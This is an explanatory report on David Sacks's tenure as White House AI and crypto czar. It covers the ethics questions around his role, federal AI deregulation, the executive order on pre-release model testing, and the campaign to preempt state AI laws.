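# David Sacks's influence on AI safety policy as White House AI and Crypto Czar

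## What was the AI czar's job, and what did Sacks want from it?

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026, with the informal title "AI and crypto czar". Before that, he was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace software company Yammer, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He also co-hosted the *All-In* podcast. In June 2024 he hosted donors to Trump's campaign at his house in San Francisco, and a month later he addressed the Republican convention.

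American AI policy reversed while Sacks was in the White House. Under President Joe Biden, the federal government had begun asking developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to account for the risks. The Trump administration instead aimed to speed up development. Then, from spring 2026, it turned partly back towards testing advanced models before release. People often credit or blame Sacks for the turn towards speed. How much credit or blame he deserves depends first on what his job let him do, which was less than the word "czar" suggests.

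### An adviser with a title

Trump announced the appointment on Truth Social on 5 December 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported for Bloomberg that the position was new and that Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and crypto. McKenzie (2024), in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*, pointed out that the position needed no Senate confirmation because it was purely advisory. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (2024) said Sacks would have "no legal authority". Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) noted that real czars can issue orders, and said it was unclear how much authority anyone could build "with only one foot in government".

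He did have access to the president and a brief that crossed departments. In *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, Nover described the task as coordinating a sprawling bureaucracy to carry out a deregulatory approach Trump had already chosen. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited December 2024 press reports that the transition team had shrunk the role because Sacks would neither give up Craft Ventures nor become a full-time official.

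Accounts disagree about when Sacks also became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that studies questions and makes recommendations but does not set policy. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* dates the council's founding to March 2026 and treats the co-chairmanship as a new job. The official documents point to January 2025. Trump signed the founding order on January 23, 2025, and its text in the Federal Register (2025) makes the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, Sacks's formal title, a co-chair. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) from the same month gives the same account.

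In March 2026 Trump finally appointed outside members to PCAST. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted thirteen, nearly all of them current or former technology chief executives, and noted that the same announcement confirmed Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as co-chairs. For most of his time as czar, Sacks had co-chaired a council with no outside members, so his influence can hardly have come from it.

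### The 130 days

Sacks served as a special government employee, a category meant for temporary experts. Federal law limits these employees to 130 days of service in any 365-day period. In December 2024 Sacks wrote that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 250 working days in a year is 125, which is just under the limit. But the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the federal conflict-of-interest rules, counts any day on which the employee does more than trivial work, paid or not, so a few calls from California could presumably count as a day of service.

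In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked, in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) released. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day, and that they were writing on the administration's 167th business day. According to press reports the lawmakers cited, the White House held that only days on which he did the czar's work counted. It had not published a total.

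Sacks left on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Nandita Bose of Reuters noted that the 130-day cap applies to days worked, so a fourteen-month stay does not by itself break it. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) also reported that the 130 days were not consecutive. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to Sacks, was unconvinced. It counted 292 business days between the inauguration and his departure, and stressed that such employees count their own days and that no mechanism exists to remove one who overstays. Comparing 292 days with 130 is a little harsh, since the cap applies to any 365-day period and fourteen months allow somewhat more than 130 days in total. Without a published log, nobody outside the White House can tell whether he kept to the limit.

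Six months after Sacks left the post, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* that Sacks was still talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation. Jay Clayton became the next AI czar in October 2026.

### The investments

The day count mattered because temporary status brought looser ethics rules. Sacks could remain a paid partner at Craft Ventures while advising the president. But special government employees still may not take part "personally and substantially" in government matters in which they have a financial interest. In December 2024, Lai and Lowenkron expected this rule to force Sacks to step aside from matters affecting his holdings.

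Waivers removed most of that obstacle. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived "any conflict of interest" on general matters about digital assets, in a memo quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, and Warrington reasoned that the remainder, under 3.8% of Sacks's investments, was too small to affect Sacks's integrity. On the AI side, Axios (2025) reported in June on another memo that showed Sacks selling stakes in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

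Sacks and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR report from December 2025. The New York Times counted at least 449, a figure repeated in Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. These totals give little indication of the size of each stake, and by 2025 a large share of all software companies had "ties to AI". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" which worked "like a presidential pardon in advance".

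The Times concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally. Fortune (2025) reported that he denied this. On his podcast, he said that he had sold promising holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. The sales are a fair answer to the charge that he gave up nothing. His claim about the ethics office is harder to reconcile with the crypto waiver, which rests on a finding that his interest was *small*, not that he had none. Warrington also wrote in the waiver memo that the decision was ultimately the White House's.

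Sacks's stated opinions aligned with his remaining investments, so outsiders can't tell whether money shaped his advice. Even Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that his bigger problem was Sacks's judgment.

### The order Trump revoked

The AI policy Sacks inherited rested largely on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and this one covered consumer protection, civil rights, hiring and government purchasing. The part that applied to frontier developers used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defence.

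Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (above the estimates for any model then public) had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security, and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers could release a model after reporting this information, because the order did not create a licensing system.

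Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and signed a replacement three days later. Its stated policy, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave three officials, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed the new policy.

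Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before Trump picked Sacks. The platform that the Republican National Committee adopted in the summer of 2024 pledged the repeal because, as McKenzie quoted it, the order "hinders innovation". When Trump picked Sacks that December, Axios listed the repeal among the promises the new administration had already made.

### What Sacks argued

In office, Sacks argued for his policies mainly by citing competition with China. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) quotes his defense of the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, in which he said that separate state rules would "stymie innovation" and let China "race ahead". The column replies that the administration worries about China only until American companies want to sell there. Bose noted that Sacks presided over a loosening of Biden-era limits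 on AI chip shipments to China. Anyone who thinks the race is close enough for a state law to lose it should also be wary of selling China chips. Supporters of the sales answer that buying American chips keeps China dependent on them, so the two positions may be consistent.

The race argument is much weaker against cheap rules than expensive ones. Biden's order mainly required frontier companies to report the results of their safety tests, which costs very little compared with training a model.

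Arguing against early regulation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks warned of "1,200 different AI laws in the states" and said the country could lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. His figure appears to count bills, since The Public's Radio reported that states had passed more than 100 laws, most of them about deepfakes or about disclosing how AI models operate. His worry about a patchwork of laws still has some merit, because a small company can struggle to follow even a few dozen conflicting rules. But a legislature that waits until the harm is plain may find the industry harder to regulate by then, and Sacks gave no date or condition for when rules would stop being premature.

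He also saw pessimism about AI as a danger in itself. At Davos he cited Stanford research in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% of Americans, and said he feared that overregulation would cause a "fit of pessimism". He gave Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres as an example of overregulation. The survey figures cannot show that regulation causes pessimism. People may distrust AI partly because they think nobody is supervising it, in which case sensible rules would make them more optimistic. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 69% of voters supported Biden's order, including 64% of Republicans. The group's leanings are a reason to discount the result somewhat, but the bias would have to be very large for the public to be hostile to safety rules.

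At Davos, by Bove's account, Sacks responded to warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by saying that this "doomer" outlook amounted to a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States. His argument addresses the harm fear can do but not whether the fear is justified. If there is a real chance of disaster, slowing the industry might be worthwhile. Warnings also came from within the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whom Sacks would attack repeatedly, had said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves and wanted "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Bannon, from the other end of politics, asked NPR's reporter, "Where's the risk mitigation?"

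### Three tests of influence

An adviser's opinions can match a government's decisions without having caused them. Trump chose Sacks knowing roughly what he thought, so agreement between the two men is weak evidence on its own. Three questions do better:

1. Did Sacks hold the pen, or have formal authority over the decision?
2. Did the outcome change after he acted?
3. Would other people have produced the same result without him?

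Evidence of an adviser's influence can be misleading. A document's named author may be writing down what others decided, and a change that follows a phone call may have been coming anyway. An adviser who blocks something, as critics say Sacks did when Trump cancelled a signing in May 2026, may leave no document behind. The most important question is what others would have done without the adviser. Nobody can observe that, so the best available evidence is what they had promised or lobbied for beforehand.

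Little suggests that Sacks was responsible for the revocation of Biden's order. He had no power to revoke it himself, and Trump signed the revocation on or before Sacks's first day in the job. Sacks could have helped with the drafting during the transition, but the reporting on his appointment gives no sign of it. Republicans had committed themselves to repeal months earlier, and many others wanted the order gone. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had called the draft "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures", and the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group NetChoice had strongly criticised the final version.

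Sacks was raising money for Trump in June 2024, shortly before the party adopted its platform, and a donor can influence a platform. But no evidence ties him to that sentence, and Cruz's objections went back to 2023. Based on what is known, the revocation would have happened with someone else in the job, or with no one. The replacement order is less clear-cut because it named his post as one of the three responsible for the action plan, which Sacks did help write.

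## Which federal AI decisions did Sacks drive, and which did others drive?

### The AI Action Plan

Sacks co-signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, the 28-page strategy that the White House published on 23 July 2025. The other signatories were Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. The three tied the plan to Trump's "vision of global AI dominance".

Several people helped write the AI Action Plan. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) credited Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist turned White House policy adviser. But the plan came out through the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, according to *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* (GovCIO). Dean Ball, then an adviser in that office, did much of the drafting. The charter for a House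 subcommittee's January 2026 hearing on the plan, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, 2026), listed Kratsios as the witness.

Most of the plan aimed to speed up American AI. Goldman's summary lists looser federal and state rules, more data centres and energy, and exports of American technology to approved countries, with limits on China's access. At the launch, which his podcast co-hosted, Sacks called the consequences of losing the AI race "unthinkable".

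The plan also made safety recommendations, which got less attention. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, fund research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. These recommendations didn't bind AI developers, but they gave federal testers a reason to continue their work, and Sacks signed the plan. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan and listed model evaluations among the agencies' responses.

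Sacks therefore helped write the plan, but another czar would also have produced a deregulatory one, because Trump's January order had already demanded a plan and set its aim. Sacks may well have changed the emphasis, though his contributions are hard to distinguish from those of Krishnan, Kratsios or Ball.

### Decisions at the Commerce Department

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up under Biden, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping "safety" suited Sacks's view of the subject, but Lutnick made the decision. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* credits Lutnick with raising CAISI's profile by expanding its mandate. CAISI continued to test frontier models despite its new name.

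Lutnick's department also controls chip exports. In May 2025 it withdrew Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. Sacks and Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, had argued against the rule.

In 2025 the administration first tightened, then loosened, its limits on chip sales to China. In April it restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed the sales again in July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

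Huang's lobbying and the trade talks explain the reversal better than Sacks's presence does, since he held the same job in April and in July. The argument, also made by Sacks, that selling to China keeps it dependent on American chips probably made it easier for Trump to approve the sales. But Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and its own access to the president, and would have pressed for the sales whoever was czar.

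### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

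The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Kahn called this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but its wider release did not get the same scrutiny.

Sacks left within weeks of the announcement of Mythos, so it is hard to tell which opened the way for testing, though Mythos seems the better explanation. According to Pigman's AFP report *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), even Sacks accepted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate, but he objected to the remedy. On his podcast in May, he said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already withholding such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using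 Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. His argument about withholding works only if every company with a dangerous model chooses restraint.

Bessent became the main official on the issue and met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI executives. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, came to lead the group that wanted an order, which included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. TechCentral.ie placed Wiles and Bessent in a middle camp that favoured voluntary early access for the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were "AI hawks" who feared misuse and wanted to keep the technology from China.

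CAISI had meanwhile signed agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). But its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information, and Kahn described a fight between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should lead the testing. According to WIRED, Lutnick played little part in the order, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to models.

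Some officials wanted to go further than voluntary testing. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Mandatory approval therefore had a powerful opponent inside the White House who disagreed with Sacks over the order.

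### The signing that Trump cancelled

White House staff began briefing industry officials on the order on Tuesday night, 19 May, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. On Wednesday they invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday afternoon.

Sacks had joined a review of the text that week, and officials thought he would support it. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), published in Politico, reports that on Wednesday night he began to object that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", in the words of a senior White House official. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow them down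 and help China. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some executives already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

The official who blamed Sacks had reason to be angry, because Sacks's call had blindsided the staff, but Politico's two other sources also said Sacks raised objections with Trump before the planned release. Trump's public explanation closely matched what Sacks had reportedly told him.

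Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quoted a source who gave a different main reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". That is probably true and explains why he was easy to persuade, but something else must explain the timing, because he already hated regulation on Wednesday, when his staff were sending out invitations.

Sacks may not have been the only one to call Trump. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk disputed this, writing that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Even if they are right, the industry had other ways to reach the president. Semafor reported that the campaign worked because Musk and others could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's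 office.

Four people told Politico that the ceremony was delayed partly because some chief executives could not come at short notice. That could explain the delay, but not why the text changed.

Sacks's call was probably the immediate cause of the cancellation, and it probably worked because Trump already leaned that way and much of the industry wanted changes. How much Sacks mattered depends partly on whether Musk and Zuckerberg also reached Trump that morning, which is disputed. If they did, Trump might have cancelled without hearing from Sacks.

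Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that stopping the order was self-defeating for people who feared government meddling, because the government would still seek early access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. The White House's treatment of Mythos supports this prediction. They granted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback in a fast race, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one.

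### What changed before 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off a decision forever. Wiles and Bessent attended the deciding meeting on 1 June, and Sacks dialled in. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

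Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole leaked draft, so readers can compare it with the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | Leaked May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
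| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out mandatory licensing | Present | Present, in the same words |
| Official who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that institute |

Under both texts, agencies had 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design the framework for early access. If the NSA's director judged a model to be over the threshold, it would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then let the government examine it before giving it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government would help choose. The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the government could have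 it for more than a month before the public does. Much of the press coverage instead described the 30 days as time before *public* release.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quoted a source who credited Sacks with securing the 30-day window, keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and getting agreement that the order would cover only advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against licensing.

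The leaked draft already had all of these except the 30-day window. Sacks may have won the others earlier, while reviewing the text. If so, he had them before he phoned Trump, and the cancellation gained him only the shorter window and a twelve-day delay.

Even the shorter testing window was not solely Sacks's doing. Before the cancellation, industry officials had asked the White House to cut it from 90 days to 14. Trump agreed to 30 because he felt that enough of the industry accepted it, according to WIRED's sources. The cut may also matter less than it appears to, because both 90 and 30 days are upper limits in a voluntary scheme, and a company could have offered two weeks under either version. Still, the lower limit sets a lower expectation, and testers will find fewer flaws in one month than in three.

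Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in a note for his lobbying firm, BGR, that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway" (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) also calls the two texts "nearly identical". Cooksey is right about the document, but if Sacks was the person who kept testing voluntary in earlier drafts, he had a larger success that comparing the two texts would not reveal. Wiles's rebuke to Hassett suggests that Sacks would have had help.

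The signed order brought back part of the Biden order that Trump had revoked in January 2025. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests, while Trump's requires nothing of them and instead prepares the government to test models itself. A former federal official told CyberScoop's Derek Johnson (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to do more on their own.

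Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the framework works. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, records a coalition's 9 September request that Trump publish it. The coalition objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to frontier models.

In early May, The Verge concluded that Sacks had lost his influence. Within three weeks, he helped stop an order that the chief of staff and the treasury secretary both wanted. The Verge was plainly wrong about his access to Trump, but closer to right about the direction of policy. Sacks could not keep pre-release testing off the agenda, and when his opponents regrouped, he delayed them by less than two weeks.

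### The Accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and allows for future laws.

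Zuckerberg appears to have drafted the Trump AI accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that he pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who gave a similar account of the accord's origins. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event for the accord but did not sign it.

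The evidence for Sacks's involvement is a post on X in which he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and thanked Trump for his leadership. Amodei, who also signed, called the pact only "a start". Sacks had been recommending something close to self-policing, and he may have encouraged it in private. But his praise after the event is weak evidence that he caused the pact, and Zuckerberg had his own reasons to prefer a pledge to a law.

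Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, called him the "AI czar", Sacks's old informal title. Vance and Bessent joined the task force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), also listed Emil Michael and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, among others, and said the group answers to Trump and Wiles. Neither Carter's report nor the AP's lists Sacks as a member. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

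Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune. That is a much broader group than the technology executives who signed the Accord.

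## Did the campaign to override state AI laws succeed?

By December 2026 the campaign had not overridden any state AI law. Congress had rejected it twice, and no court had ruled in its favour. But it had helped stop a bill in Utah, and it had probably added to the pressure that weakened Colorado's law.

State laws mattered because Congress had passed no general AI safety law. Once Trump revoked Biden's order, the main binding American rules for frontier developers came from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt instead with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

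Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Normally this takes an act of Congress, so the campaign started there.

### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it for the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

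The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise he had negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart. He continued to work for preemption.

Even without Sacks, Congress would very likely have tried and failed to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. He supported it, but legislators wrote it, and the industry wanted it anyway. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025.

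Republicans tried again that autumn, and in November they were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more guarded, saying states should keep "some role", according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*. By early December Scalise had conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for the measure.

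### The leaked order and the signed one

While Scalise was still looking for votes, a draft executive order leaked that told federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A summary of the draft seen by Axios gave Sacks a role in most of the work assigned to agencies. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December 2025, with Sacks, Cruz and Lutnick beside him.

Sacks kept a large role in the signed order. The commerce secretary had to consult him when identifying burdensome state laws, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025). He was to work with the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on a possible national reporting standard. He also had to recommend a preemption law to Congress. The draft had paired him with the White House's director of legislative affairs for that task, but the signed order paired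 him with Kratsios.

The biggest change was a list of exemptions. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), Sacks and Kratsios could not recommend that Congress preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions apply only to that recommendation, not to the instruction to sue states. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would not push back on "kids safety", but that was a statement of intent.

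Populist conservatives had wanted much more. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had spoken out against preemption, as had Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer allied with Bannon. Axios reported that they called preemption a bailout for Big Tech. Their attempt to rewrite the order failed, since the signed text kept the lawsuits and the threats to federal grants, but they may have helped secure the exemptions. In the week of the signing, Sacks defended the order on X by responding to conservative worries about children, local communities, creative workers and censorship.

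Of all the attempts at preemption, the executive order shows Sacks's influence most clearly. It gave his post formal duties, and he defended it publicly before and after Trump signed it. It is harder to say what would have happened without him. Trump already wanted a single standard, and after two defeats in Congress, an order was the obvious remaining option. Another adviser might well have written one, though perhaps with a smaller role for the AI czar.

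### Weapons without a statute

The order cannot itself cancel a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, withhold federal money from states, and ask agencies to claim powers of their own.

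The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. One of its arguments is that these laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. Courts do strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, but California's SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same. The commerce argument is also difficult to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

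The task force can also argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, but there are hardly any federal AI regulations, partly because the administration has worked to remove them. A free speech argument may have better prospects. The order objects to state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Courts are warier of making a company publish its opinions than of making it publish facts, and a required report on a model's catastrophic risks contains some of both.

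The campaign threatens states' funding through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to the programme's non-deployment funds, the money not needed for building networks. Agencies must also consider attaching similar conditions to their other discretionary grants. The threat's weakness is that Congress, which controls federal spending, never told states that broadband money depended on their AI laws. Still, state treasurers have to plan for a possible loss of the money before any judge rules on the conditions.

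The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws. The theory is that a state law can require a company to deceive its customers by forcing it to change its model's "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement to that effect. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also stretches the meaning of deception, since a duty to guard against discrimination doesn't require a company to say anything false.

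The leaked draft had given the FTC 90 days for this task, but the commission took more than six months after the signing to publish a proposal. By late November 2026, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What happened to the state laws

| State measure | What happened | Likely effect of the federal campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 286 | Blocked | Strong: the White House opposed it in writing before it died |
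| Colorado's AI Act | Delayed in 2025, weakened in 2026 | Moderate: lawsuits added to pressure inside the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weakened in negotiations, then signed | Weak: the governor signed it after Trump's order |
| California's SB 53 | Passed, still in force | None so far |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | None so far |

Utah is the clearest success for the White House. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Operators of big chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed"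 to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

The sequence of events suggests that White House opposition helped kill HB 286, though bills die for many reasons. The White House did not offer changes that would have made the bill acceptable. Its opposition is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise two months earlier to leave child safety alone, since HB 286 was partly a child safety bill. Sacks was still AI czar, but another White House office sent the letter.

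Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote. Many things affect a local primary, so the result cannot show that Utah's Republicans wanted his bill.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) names Florida, along with Utah, as a state where the White House directly pressured Republican allies. The pressure on Florida is less well documented than the letter to Utah. Governor DeSantis had already publicly opposed preemption, so the White House had less reason to expect him to cooperate.

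xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. The legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably made legislators more eager to settle the matter, but some weakening was likely even if the federal government had done nothing. Local businesses had disliked the original law from the start. Polis, a Democrat, had signed it in 2024 with stated reservations, and in August 2025 the legislature had already delayed it to the end of June 2026.

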